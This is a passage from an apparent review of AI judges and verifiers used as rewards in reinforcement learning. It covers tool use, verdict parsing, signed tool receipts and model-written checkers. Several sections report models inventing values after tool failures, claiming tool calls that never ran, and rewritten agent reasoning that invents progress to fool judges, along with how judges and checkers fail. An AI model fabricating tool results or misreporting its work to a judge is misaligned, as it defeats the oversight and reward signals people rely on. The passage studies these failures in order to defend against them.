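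The constraint check uses a program as its "query." A model lists the constraints that code can test and, for each one, writes a short Python function that returns true or false for a given response. If a function crashes, the model gets the error message and tries to repair the code. The score is the share of constraints met. Replacing this check with a single score from the same model lowered accuracy on IFBench from 75.5% to 60.4%.

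Replacing the factuality check in the same way also sharply lowered the JudgeBench score, from 68.2% to 52.9%. The version of the check that was replaced used no external tool, so its benefit came from splitting the judgement into smaller questions. Studies that compare a tool-using judge with a plain one often add a tool and split the judgement at the same time, which makes it easy to credit the tool with an improvement that came from the splitting.

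### Getting the result

A judge often doesn't see what the tool returned. Web pages can be very long, so in the search tasks of *AJ-Bench* the model used as the judge first summarises each page, then judges from the summary. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers et al., 2025) describes a system in which a code interpreter can write extra tests, run them in several rounds and draw its own conclusion. The model that makes the final decision receives only that conclusion.

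Both designs put a second learned model between the tool and the judge. If the summary of a film's page leaves out the Chinese release date, the judge will treat the date as missing from the page. Neither design separately measures this loss of information. *AJ-Bench* sorts its judge's errors into four categories, none of which covers bad summaries, so such errors would probably be counted as misreading or poor reasoning.

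### Reading the result and reaching a conclusion

Most of the errors in *AJ-Bench* happen after the judge has called the right tool. The table gives each category's share of DeepSeek's wrong verdicts, in per cent:

| Tasks | Missing tool call | Wrong tool | Misread output | Right evidence, wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 12 | about 0 | 57 | 31 |
| Deep search | 4 | 2 | 40 | 54 |
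| Files | 5 | 2 | 56 | 37 |
| Databases | 6 | 3 | 49 | 42 |
| Presentations | 22 | about 0 | 67 | 11 |
| Word documents | about 0 | about 0 | 67 | 33 |
| Spreadsheets | 20 | about 0 | 60 | 20 |

These figures are shares of the judge's errors, not error rates. The shares for file tasks match 41 wrong verdicts in the 129 attempts: 23 misreadings, 15 cases of wrong reasoning and 3 problems with tool calls. If those counts are right, the judge misread the evidence in about 18% of its file-task judgements and reasoned wrongly from good evidence in about 12%. The office rows are much less certain, because the shares for presentations could come from as few as nine errors.

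One misreading involved VoteNet, a neural network for recognising objects in 3D scenes. The agent had to find and fix a bug in one of the network's files. A layer expected 256 input channels when it should have expected 512, but the agent changed an unrelated line. The judge read all several hundred lines of the right file and carefully traced the code related to the agent's change. It never checked the faulty layer's input width.

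The team classifies this case as misread output, but the judge doesn't seem to have misread anything. It failed to find the bug on its own, and the agent's edit led it to look in the wrong place. The file gave the judge everything else it needed, but it didn't know what to look for. A test suite for the same task would have included that knowledge, because its author would have known what the repaired code should do.

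In another case, the agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a separate folder. The judge compared the files correctly and found seven pairs of duplicates, but one copy of each pair was still in the original folder. The benchmark's own script counts this as a failure because it requires both copies to move. The judge considered that reading of the task, but called the agent's choice to leave one copy behind "defensible and consistent" and accepted the attempt. In the error calculation for fallible readers, this is a judge overruling a "fail". The decision is understandable because people who clean up duplicates usually want to keep one copy, but the instruction was to move all the files with duplicate content.

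Longer reasoning doesn't reliably fix these errors. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek scored 77.3 without extended reasoning and 77.1 with it.

### Recording the verdict

A judge's correct findings can be lost at the simplest step, recording the verdict. In one task, an agent had to find a particular mathematics paper and rename it `answer.html`, but it read 51 papers and renamed none. The judge correctly found that the required file was missing, yet the recorded verdict was a pass.

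*AJ-Bench* suggests that either the judge ran out of tokens before giving a final verdict or the software that extracts the verdict picked up an earlier passage. The paper classifies the case under missing tool calls, although the judge had made the call that mattered and drawn the right conclusion from it. Because the table has no category for recording errors, it doesn't show how common they are.

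*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* shows how far a parsing error can spread. A language model without tools graded another model's answers to trivia questions, and the parser read every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. The first run produced 190 verdicts of CORRECT and 10 of RETRACTED, which marked answers that the tested model had withdrawn. These results implied that the tested model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, had answered every question correctly on its first attempt. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read transcripts in which it gave wrong answers. They fixed the parser by matching whole words and testing for INCORRECT first, then regraded the saved transcripts at little cost.

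If this parser had supplied the reward in training, responses would have earned the same reward whether the judge called them right or wrong. Under GRPO, every advantage in a group of such responses is zero, so training would have stalled and someone would probably have investigated. A parser that fails only on some phrasings is more dangerous, because the policy still gets a useful signal most of the time and can learn to write responses that lead the judge to use those phrasings.

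Counting how often each verdict appears is an easy way to catch the first kind of bug, but it would not catch the single pass in the file task. A better safeguard against both is to have the judge return its verdict in a fixed field, as Findeis and colleagues do with structured output, and to treat a missing verdict as missing rather than guess it from the text.

### The same judge with and without tools

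Xu and colleagues tested the same models with and without code execution on a wide range of tasks, so their results show where the tool matters. The judges picked the better of two responses without an answer key. The last column shows TIR-Judge, a version of Qwen3-8B that the team trained to use the interpreter. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| What the judge compares | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no code | Gemini 2.5 Flash, code | Qwen3-8B, no code | Qwen3-8B, code | TIR-Judge 8B, code |
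|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 75.0 | 84.0 | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 85.5 | 87.5 | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 68.8 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 76.6 |
| Short programs (MBPP-Plus) | 86.5 | 85.2 | 57.8 | 54.3 | 68.8 |
| Harder programs (CodeJudgeBench) | 66.5 | 66.3 | 60.8 | 54.9 | 69.3 |
| Mixed constraints (IFBench) | 69.3 | 68.5 | 61.3 | 52.5 | 68.9 |
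| Chat (RewardBench) | 95.0 | 90.9 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 94.7 |

Code execution helped both untrained judges on precise instructions and on mathematics. One IFEval prompt asks for a letter written entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. The trained judge ran a few lines of Python, which counted 58 Os in response A and 60 in response B. The code also found lower-case letters in B, so the judge correctly chose A. Qwen3-8B without code counted 23 and 20 and rejected both responses. It then preferred B, claiming that 20 was more than 23.

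Neither untrained judge got better at judging programs when it could run code. This result is more surprising, because running code seems the obvious way to judge it. A likely reason is that running a program only shows what it outputs, and the judge still has to work out what the output should have been. These judges had to write their own tests, without the expected outputs that a test suite provides.

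Training made a large difference to Qwen3-8B, but it improved the model's judgement as well as its use of the tool, so the difference doesn't isolate the tool's effect. Neither do the gains of up to 6.4% and 7.7% in the paper's abstract, which are over other teams' judges. For the fairest comparison, Xu and colleagues trained a control on the same data with code execution switched off. The version with code was more accurate than this text-only control on reasoning and instruction-following, but slightly worse on chat and safety.

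The largest loss occurred when untrained Qwen3-8B scored responses one at a time instead of comparing two. Code execution cut its accuracy on IFBench from 55.9% to 27.1%. Random scores would give about 50%, so the judge probably failed to return usable scores in many cases rather than judging badly. Syntax errors, at about 5%, seem too rare to explain the drop. After training, the same model reached 66.8% in this setting.

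For factual answers, the benefit Findeis and colleagues measured from tools depended largely on how they prompted the judge without tools. They generated pairs of long factual answers and inserted errors into one answer of each pair. Their tool splits an answer into separate claims and searches the web for each one. It raised GPT-4o's agreement with the known labels from 63% to 81% when the judge without tools had a one-line prompt to pick the better answer. With a more detailed prompt, which also asked it to write its own answer first, the judge without tools reached 78%, and the tool raised this to 80%. Better instructions alone achieved most of what the tool seemed to add. Badshah and colleagues found much the same in their control without search results. The inserted errors also suit a tool that checks claims one by one, so the advantage could be smaller on mistakes that models make by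 themselves.

Tools help most when a program can count, calculate or look up the missing evidence and the result needs little interpretation. This was true of the office tasks in *AJ-Bench*, where tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score by 18 to 31 points. Tools add little when the judge can already answer from what it knows, or when it doesn't know what a correct result would look like. They can do harm when search results displace what the judge correctly knew, when there is nothing to compute, as in ordinary chat, or when the judge uses the tool so badly that it never reaches a verdict. Most of these judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use their tools better. The harm from poor tool use should shrink first, since training already removed most of it in an 8-billion-parameter model. Knowing what to look for in a file of several hundred lines is a harder problem, which access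 to the file doesn't solve.

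## Responses that imitate tool results

A judge can read its whole input correctly and still reach the wrong verdict, because the policy may have written some of the text that looks like tool output. Suppose the 212-word report on the town bridge ended with the line "Length checked with a word counter: 198 words." A judge that mistakes this line for the result of a real count will approve the length.

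The mistake is easy to make because many judges receive the policy's reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' output and the final answer as one piece of text. In that text, a sentence claiming that the tests passed can look much like the output of a test run. In the misreadings from *AJ-Bench*, by contrast, the judge started from real output.

### Why careful reading isn't enough

If a judge receives only a text, its chance of accepting the response depends only on that text. It must therefore accept a forged record and a genuine one equally often when they contain exactly the same characters, so J is zero on such pairs. This is true of any model with any prompt, however long it reasons, even if it answers partly at random.

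Even imperfect forgeries limit how well any judge can do. Suppose 90% of them look just like genuine records and the other 10% contain a slip that no genuine record would contain. The best possible judge accepts every genuine record and rejects every forgery with a slip, but it also accepts the remaining 90% of forgeries, so its J is 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10. In general, J cannot exceed the total variation distance between genuine and forged records, which is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Training could shrink this distance, because forgeries with slips would receive less reward than forgeries without them.

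To do better, the judge needs information from outside the text. *Provenance* is a record of where a piece of evidence came from, kept in a system the policy cannot write to.

An experiment on computer networks illustrates the argument. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, describe a system in which agents configure routers and trusted software decides whether the job is complete. The software collects observations from the routers and records the source, command and time of each one. The team compared it with a baseline that assessed only the visible content of the observations:

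| Evidence | Network works? | Accepted on content alone | Accepted with provenance checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and current | Yes | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| From the wrong router | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Substituted record | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected before a fault | No | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected after the fault | No | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The baseline accepted all 27 files with bad provenance because their content was satisfactory. In 18 of these cases the network worked, so the provenance checks rejected good outcomes because the evidence for them was invalid. A designer who uses such checks in training tolerates some false negatives.

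### Values invented after a tool failed

A response can imitate a tool result when the tool returned nothing usable, when it never ran, or when it returned a true observation that the policy's account contradicts. A judge with the full record can catch an invented value or a false account by comparing it with the tool's output. To catch a call that was never made, the judge also has to know that the record is complete.

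Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what a model does when a tool fails. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, such as a bank's accounts or a warehouse's stock, and forced the model to call a tool that always returned an unusable result. The main analysis covers 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and prompted it to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

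It gave a dishonest response in 14.10% of cases, or 97 of the 688. In all but one of these it presented a value that the result couldn't support, and in the other it gave a false reason for declining. The rate depended heavily on what the tool returned:

| Tool result | Status reported by the tool | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by a redaction mark | Success | 45.3% |
| Value replaced by garbled text | Success | 23.3% |
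| Outdated or unavailable value | Success | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | Success | 14.0% |
| No data | Success | 8.1% |
| Cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| Server error | Error | 0.0% |
| Time limit exceeded | Error | 0.0% |

The model always reported the failure honestly when the tool's output stated it, but often didn't when it had to notice the failure itself. The 45.3% should be read with care because the team also counted it as fabrication when the model repeated the redaction mark or the garbled text as if it were the answer. A judge should catch that more easily than an invented account balance. A larger Gemini model assigned the labels, and the team checked them against human labels on only 30 responses.

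Adding an instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before the answer cut the dishonest share to 0.87%. This is impressive for one short instruction, but the status line would be a poor safeguard in a reward because the policy writes it. If a reported success earned more than a reported failure, training could teach the policy to write "OK" even when retrieval failed. Sethi and colleagues also suggest having software turn unusable results into explicit errors before the model sees them, which seems more robust because the policy has no part in it.

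Models seem to invent details much less often when the tool works. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks that required a tool. The tools returned values chosen to contradict what a model would probably remember. The models added invented details to real output in only 0.13 to 2.42% of tasks, but skipped the tool in 12 to 29%. Skipping a tool is not in itself forgery, because a model can answer from memory without claiming to have looked anything up.

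### Tool calls that never happened

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) counted how often models claim a result without having run anything. Thirteen models worked with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. A rule marked an attempt as fabricated if no tool had returned anything but the answer asserted a tool's action or result. The fabrication rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are lower bounds, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

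The software around the models caused much of this problem. The models were supposed to write an action, wait for its result and then write a final answer. If they wrote the action and the answer together, the software accepted the answer and never ran the action. This happened in 462 of the 469 attempts in which proprietary models made no tool call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of attempts under this software and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. So the rates depend on both the model and the software, and better software would remove much of the problem.

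The study also shows that graders often accept such answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of the ordinary tasks that Gurram could check. A simple text comparison with the benchmark's reference answers gave it a score of 63.4%, a panel of three language models gave it 29.4%, and a program that checked the tool calls and their results gave it 5.6%. People sometimes accepted such answers too. Three annotators labelled 100 attempts, and their majority disagreed with the program on 18 of the 85 it could check. In eight of those 18, the model had described a plausible result without running a tool.

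The annotators and judges had only the benchmark's reference answers, not the correct tool results. The reference answers mostly describe the task without stating its solution, so the annotators and judges could tell whether a response was plausible but not whether it was true.

### False accounts beside true observations

The policy's account of its observations may mislead even a judge that has the true observations. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests this with 800 recorded attempts at 659 web tasks, such as shopping, booking and finding information. Each record includes the agent's reasoning, its actions and what it observed, including screenshots. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrote the reasoning at every step but left the actions and observations unchanged, so any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the reasoning.

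In one task, the agent had to book a hot-spring package starting on 30 March but clicked on 31 March. In its original reasoning, the agent wrote that it needed to select 30 March, and the judge noticed the error. When the reasoning was rewritten to include a claim that the site had confirmed the right date, the judge accepted the attempt.

The rewrites fall into two classes. *Style-based* rewrites add no claims and only make the reasoning sound more confident or more careful. *Content-based* rewrites add false claims that invent progress, blame imaginary faults in the website, or quietly redefine the task. The judges were nine models that can read images.

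Invented progress had the largest effect, raising the false positive rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 percentage points. More confident wording typically raised rates by 5 to 10 points, and reasoning that merely appeared more careful had a relatively small effect. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 mini were affected less than most judges, which the paper attributes to their stronger visual reasoning. A judge's accuracy on the original records did not predict how much it would be affected.

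The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 90%, is relative. In one comparison, GPT-4o's false positive rate rose by 27.3 points, or 93.8%, which implies that it went from about 29% to about 56%. A relative figure can make a small change look large. The paper reports a 117% increase for o4-mini under another kind of rewrite, but that was a rise of 7.5 points from a base of about 6%.

Misreading screenshots is only part of the explanation. When GPT-4o received text descriptions instead of screenshots, invented progress still raised its false positive rate by 17.5 points. In the cases the paper examines more closely, judges accepted claims that the recorded actions clearly contradicted, or treated effort as completion. The indistinguishability argument doesn't apply to these cases, because the record contained evidence against the false claims. The judges gave that evidence too little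 weight, so a better judge could in principle fix the problem.

The fixes helped only partly. Warning the judge in the prompt not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the increase under invented progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B. Giving the judge a list of key requirements helped less consistently. More computation helped mainly against changes of style. Against invented progress, taking the majority of 32 verdicts instead of 4 lowered GPT-4o's increase only from about 93% to 84%, and these again seem to be relative increases.

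The fixes also made judges reject more successful attempts. With strong warnings, or with the reasoning removed, the rewrites overturned as much as 30 to 40% fewer correct rejections, but recall, the share of successful attempts that the judge accepts, fell by 10 to 20 points. A fix that lowers false positives by 9 points and recall by 10 makes J slightly worse. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that these fixes mostly make the judge stricter without making it better at distinguishing real progress from invented progress.

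### Evidence files with visible defects

Zhang and colleagues found a more complete failure. They took six valid files of network evidence and made four altered versions of each. One contained an outdated snapshot, one attributed output to a command outside the agreed checks, one included an observation that a later one contradicted, and one presented a monitoring summary as raw device output. Two model-based verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every file three times with no indication of which were altered.

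Both accepted all six valid files and all 24 altered ones, so each has a J of zero. A small rule-based checker accepted the six valid files and rejected all 24 altered ones.

This comparison favors the checker, because the team wrote it specifically for these four defects. It would presumably miss a fifth kind, and Zhang and colleagues say that it is not a general solution. The models' failure is more informative, although it rests on only six original files. Neither model rejected any of the defective files, even though each defect was visible in the file.

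### Whether training reinforces imitation

None of these studies trained a policy. Sethi and colleagues, Soni and Gurram measured finished models, and *Gaming the Judge* altered records after the fact. The studies show that some models already imitate tool results often enough for this to come up in training, and that some judges accept false accounts. Both are conditions for an exploitable error, but the studies measured them on different models and tasks, and they don't show that the reward would make the behaviour more common.

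Evidence from training is less direct. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which trains an agent partly on a judge's reward, warns that a policy may learn to rerun the same test command several times so that the judge sees what look like attempted repairs. The designers added rule-based penalties for such patterns. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), training made a judge approve more wrong answers in some runs, but those policies became more persuasive at mathematics and did not forge tool results. On this evidence, training could plausibly reinforce imitated tool results, but this risk still needs a direct test.

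### Running the tool again

The simplest defence is to ignore the claimed result and run the tool again, so that the judge sees output from a known source. Gurram replayed 10,396 successful calls from the logs, and every result matched apart from the dates in weather forecasts. But the tools were simulated and return the same output for the same input. The replay also excluded the calendar, whose contents changed as other sessions used it.

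Many real tools are more like the calendar. Web pages change, and a payment shouldn't be repeated just to check that it went through. Basu (2026) reports in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that fetching cited web addresses again caught 78.4% of invented ones, taking 200 to 500 milliseconds per response.

A judge can also inspect what an action left behind. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ProRe that breaks an evaluation into small checks and runs them in the live environment. Such checks can show whether an expected file exists, but they can't verify a step that left no trace. And a judge that repeats whatever command the policy chose will also repeat a badly chosen test.

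### Showing the judge only the executor's log

If the judge sees only a log written by the *executor*, the software that runs the tools, the policy can't add an invented result or a false account of progress. This also lowers the judge's recall, as *Gaming the Judge* measured, because honest reasoning helps a judge understand what the actions were for.

The log also has to record the command that actually ran. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, found that software between a model and its tools can alter commands. In 47,828 shell calls from production sessions, the Bash tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, changed 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. When the failures were judged from the session records,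 95.1% were attributed to the model, although the software had caused more than half.

An accurate log of passing tests doesn't always show that the final code works. A policy could change the payment code, run only the tests for the login page, and produce an accurate log in which every test passes. Or it could run the right tests and then change the code again. A designer can prevent both by choosing the tests in advance and running them on the final version. The results will still have the specification gaps of any test suite.

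Some rewards use the log only to confirm that a call took place. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), an answer counts as correct only if a tool call succeeded and a judge found the output equivalent to the reference. This stops a policy from skipping the tool, but a successful call doesn't prove that the answer came from the tool's result.

### Signing the records

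If a log passes through software that the policy can influence, a signature can show whether anyone has changed the log. In Basu's system, the software that runs a tool creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, and *hashes* of the input and output. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the code. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened.

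Someone still has to match each sentence of a response to the right receipt. The system has the model label each claim with its source and a receipt. Models did this in about 85 to 92% of responses, and the system treats unlabelled responses as unsupported. When Basu planted false claims in 1,200 responses, the system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts. Basu states that the labelling assumes a cooperative model. Reinforcement learning can break that assumption if false labels earn reward, although the system can still catch some errors, such as a wrong count, without the labels.

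*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a stricter scheme for messages between agents. A separate signing service keeps a log that the agents cannot write to. It marks whether each result came from the agent's own report or from a trusted executor, because the two would otherwise look the same. A claim counts as proven only if the log contains a record from a source other than the agent. In an evaluation with 712 false claims, the scheme accepted ten. All ten cited a real test run that had passed before the code changed and the tests began to fail.

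Ghosh designed both the scheme and the test, so the low error rate may not carry over to other settings. The ten errors illustrate a general limit of signatures, which prove that a tool returned a result but not that the result is still true. The sender also chooses which records to disclose, so it can show one run that passed and leave out four that failed. In training, a developer can prevent this by giving the judge the complete log.

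A genuine citation or log can also pass inspection after someone has attached it to a different claim, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts*. Their receipts therefore link the exact claim, the passage that supports it, the steps that produced it and the version of the source. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) similarly requires that when an agent claims to have changed something, the claim must match a signed receipt from the same turn. Neither method shows that the agent ran the right test.

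All these schemes require trust in whoever holds the key. That is reasonable when a developer runs both the training and the tools, but less so when another company hosts the agent. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with notarised transcripts of encrypted web traffic. Notarised calls typically take less than three times as long as direct ones. The guarantee assumes that the outside services behave as specified, and the host can still withhold results it doesn't like.

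### Rules for known defects

A designer can also write a rule for each known kind of forgery, as Zhang and colleagues did. Such rules take little compute, and the judge's score can't override them. *AgentTune* (2026) describes one that caps a judge's score at 0.2 when a response shares no vocabulary with the documents that the policy retrieved. This cap should stop a judge from rewarding an answer unrelated to the documents. An invented answer on the same subject will usually share some words with them, so the cap won't apply.

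Rules can also reject good responses. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer if it contained a number that didn't appear in any tool output. For GPT-4o mini, the rule withheld 62 answers. Only 24% of these were wrong, compared with 56% of the model's answers overall, so withholding answers at random would have caught more errors. This was partly because the rule treated list numbers and parts of dates as unsupported figures. The rule also couldn't detect an invented result when no tool had run, because there was no output to compare it with.

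## Checkers and answer keys written by models

A signed log can prove that a checker ran and that a response passed, but not that the checker tests the right thing. If a language model wrote the checker, perhaps no person has looked at it.

### How a model builds a training environment

Reinforcement learning needs many tasks, each with a way to grade it, and people write these slowly. In a *synthetic environment*, a model writes the task instruction that the policy receives, the world in which the policy acts (such as a folder of files or a small website with a database), the answer key, and a program that compares the policy's result with the key. Like any model-written checker, this program then runs without the model, so the reward is repeatable, but what counts as correct comes from a learned model.

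Suppose a model writes a task that asks how many days a library book was out if a reader borrowed it on 20 February 2028 and returned it on 5 March. The right answer is 14, because 2028 is a leap year. But the model assumes that February has 28 days, computes 8 + 5 = 13, and writes a checker that accepts only 13.

The model then tests its checker with a sample solution, which also assumes 28 days and answers 13, and the checker accepts it. It tries an absurd answer, 40, and the checker rejects it. Both tests pass, so the checker is used in training, where it rejects the correct answer and rewards the wrong one every time. Comparing the key with a calendar would have exposed the mistake, but more tests of this kind wouldn't, because the key, the sample solution and the expected verdicts are all based on the same assumption.

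### Measuring model-written checkers

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. Some tasks require an agent to call functions with the right arguments, some to change the state of a simulated service such as a bank or a shop, and some to repair code. For each task, a model received the instruction and environment and wrote one checker.

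The team then ran every checker on 4,993 hidden cases. Of these, 1,566 are valid solutions, including 504 that reach the goal by a different route from the reference solution. The other 3,427 are invalid and include 798 deliberate attacks, such as faked signs of success. The team had already screened the benchmarks' own checkers and dropped 45 of the 267 original tasks, 35 of them because a program counted skipped tests as passes.

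The main score, normalised balanced accuracy, is J averaged over the tasks and multiplied by 100. These are six of the 19 models:

| Model that wrote the checkers | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Attacks accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 53.4 |
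| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 10.1% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% | 10.6 |

All 19 models wrote checkers that failed to accept valid solutions more often than they failed to reject invalid ones. The failure rates ranged from 30 to 79% for valid solutions and from 4 to 21% for invalid ones. A checker's resistance to attacks can therefore be misleading. On the tasks that change a service's state, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers accepted no attacks, but they also accepted only 23% of valid solutions.

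Most of the false negatives come from checkers that reject every solution to their task, valid or not, rather than from checkers that are a little too strict. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed for nine models, these checkers produced 88 to 96% of the false negatives. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of its 222 checkers rejected everything. Such a checker wastes computing time in training but doesn't teach the policy anything wrong, because under GRPO a group in which every response scores 0 has no effect on the policy. The library checker is worse because it rewards a wrong answer.

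### Why self-tests miss the errors

The models could test their checkers before submitting them, and many did. Yin and colleagues read the code and working notes behind 16 faulty checkers from 12 tasks to find out why the tests missed the errors. Each of these checkers imposed a condition that the task didn't require.

In a banking task, for example, the model wrote a list of permitted tools to stop an agent from making unrelated changes. The list left out a read-only query for a customer's past disputes, which the task allowed. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the checker rejected them all. In a shop task, the checker identified office items using a keyword list that lacked "headphones", so it counted two office items instead of three and rejected every valid solution.

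Eight of the 16 checkers had passed their self-tests, but those tests used only solutions that the mistaken condition allowed. One checker for the web framework Django wrongly forbade edits to certain files. Its author tested a repair in a different file, `query.py`, and it passed. Testing more repairs in `query.py` would not have revealed the problem, nor would testing incorrect repairs, because the checker could reject those for the wrong reason and still seem to work.

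The other eight checkers had never accepted a complete solution before the models submitted them. The models had tried to test each checker on one, but the test failed for some other reason. Their final messages included this failure.

One reason was a limit of 20 runs in the environment per task, which the model had to share between exploring and testing. With more reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used up the limit on 77 of 127 tasks in one agent framework, up from 4, and the overall score rose by only half a point. On the simpler function-calling tasks, the checkers written with more reasoning accepted 63 more valid solutions and 128 more invalid ones.

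Yin and colleagues chose these 16 checkers to explain known failures, so the even split between the two causes does not estimate how common each is.

### Worlds in which the task can't be done

When a model also generates the environment, a task may be impossible to complete. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues had a language model generate 500 websites in six domains, with 6,842 tasks (*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, 2026). Only 48.6% of the raw tasks could be completed.

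The websites had 12.4 defects each on average. The most common were broken links, unreachable pages and invalid or placeholder content. Missing controls and missing steps were rarer but more likely to block a task. For example, a shop's checkout page might lack the voucher box that the task mentions. Each page can look plausible by itself because the fault lies in how the pages, the database and the task fit together.

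The team's repair system converts each website into a fixed structure of pages, links, database records and tasks. Programs check the links and the data, and models check for contradictions and missing steps. The system repairs the defects, starting with those that cause others. It stops when no critical defect remains and every task has a short sequence of actions that satisfies its completion condition. After repair, 94.8% of tasks were feasible.

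That is a large improvement, but it measures only whether a task can be completed according to its own success condition. If the condition requires the wrong product in the basket, the task counts as feasible as long as some sequence of actions puts that product there. The library task would also pass, since a policy can answer 13.

### Two audits with few errors

Other projects have had much better results. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to turn existing mathematics problems into programs that generate new ones. For each problem, the model writes a question template, a generator that picks suitable values, and a program that computes the answer. In the paper's example, Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. The template replaces the numbers with *n* and *k*, the generator picks a *k* smaller than *n*, and the answer program returns *n* − *k*.

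Before anyone uses the programs, they must run without errors on sample values, and a language model checks the resulting questions for contradictions and ambiguity. The answer program must also return the known answer, 3, for the original numbers. This last check is weak by itself, since a program that returned k + 1 would also give 3, but the checks worked well together. Six PhD-level auditors solved 220 competition-level items without seeing the code and accepted all of them. Eleven of these restated the original problem. With no errors in the other 209, the true error rate is probably below 1.4%, or below 2.0% if items from the same program count only once.

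A second mode makes problems harder by changing the calculation, for example by having Alice buy *m* more apples. The new problem has no known answer to check against, so a language model must distinguish the program's answer from altered ones in at least four of five trials. The auditors at first accepted 1,733 of 2,299 such items (75.4%). Some answer programs mishandled boundary cases, some questions could be read two ways, and some values made the problem trivial. After repairs and a second audit, 95.1% were usable.

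The other project trains a policy to refute false statements. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, took 6,748 undergraduate theorems and removed one condition at a time. For example, "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2", because 2 is a counterexample. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a checker for each false statement. In this example, the checker would test whether the policy's number is both prime and even.

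An author with graduate training in mathematics judged 177 counterexamples that trained and untrained policies had proposed. The author agreed with 99 of the checkers' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections. The team traced none of the four disagreements to a faulty checker and found no reward hacking.

This is encouraging, but the audit covers only proposals from the test set, which is the safer part of the data. The team drew that set from 2,389 statements whose model-written counterexample had passed its own checker at the start. About two-thirds of the training prompts, 2,318 of 3,506, came from statements without that confirmation. The team also audited verdicts instead of code, because the checkers use shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but correct on the cases that arise. A policy trained for longer could produce cases that the shortcuts get wrong.

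### What separates the good results from the bad

The form of the answer seems to matter a great deal. A checker has one thing to test when the answer is a number or a single mathematical object, but it must allow for many ways to reach the same goal when the task is to repair a program or change a database. *VerifierBench* supports this explanation. Averaged over the 19 models, the checkers accepted 79% of valid solutions to function-calling tasks, but only 40% for code repair and 28% for changes to a service's state.

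Having an independent fact to test against probably helps too. *VeRA* had a known answer to test against in its first mode, and no errors turned up. A quarter of the items failed the first audit in its second mode, which had no such answer. But the second mode also writes harder problems, which may explain some of the difference.

Selection may explain as much as either of these. The counterexample project kept 4,707 of its 18,262 candidate statements, about a quarter, while *VerifierBench* scored every checker, including those that reject everything. If about 70 of GPT-6 Astra's 222 checkers rejected everything, as in the separate runs, the other 152 must have accepted about 98% of valid solutions and rejected about 92% of invalid ones, for a J of about 0.9. Discarding the checkers that reject everything would therefore remove most of the false negatives. Most of the remaining errors would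 be false positives, which training can reinforce.

### Training on wrong answer keys

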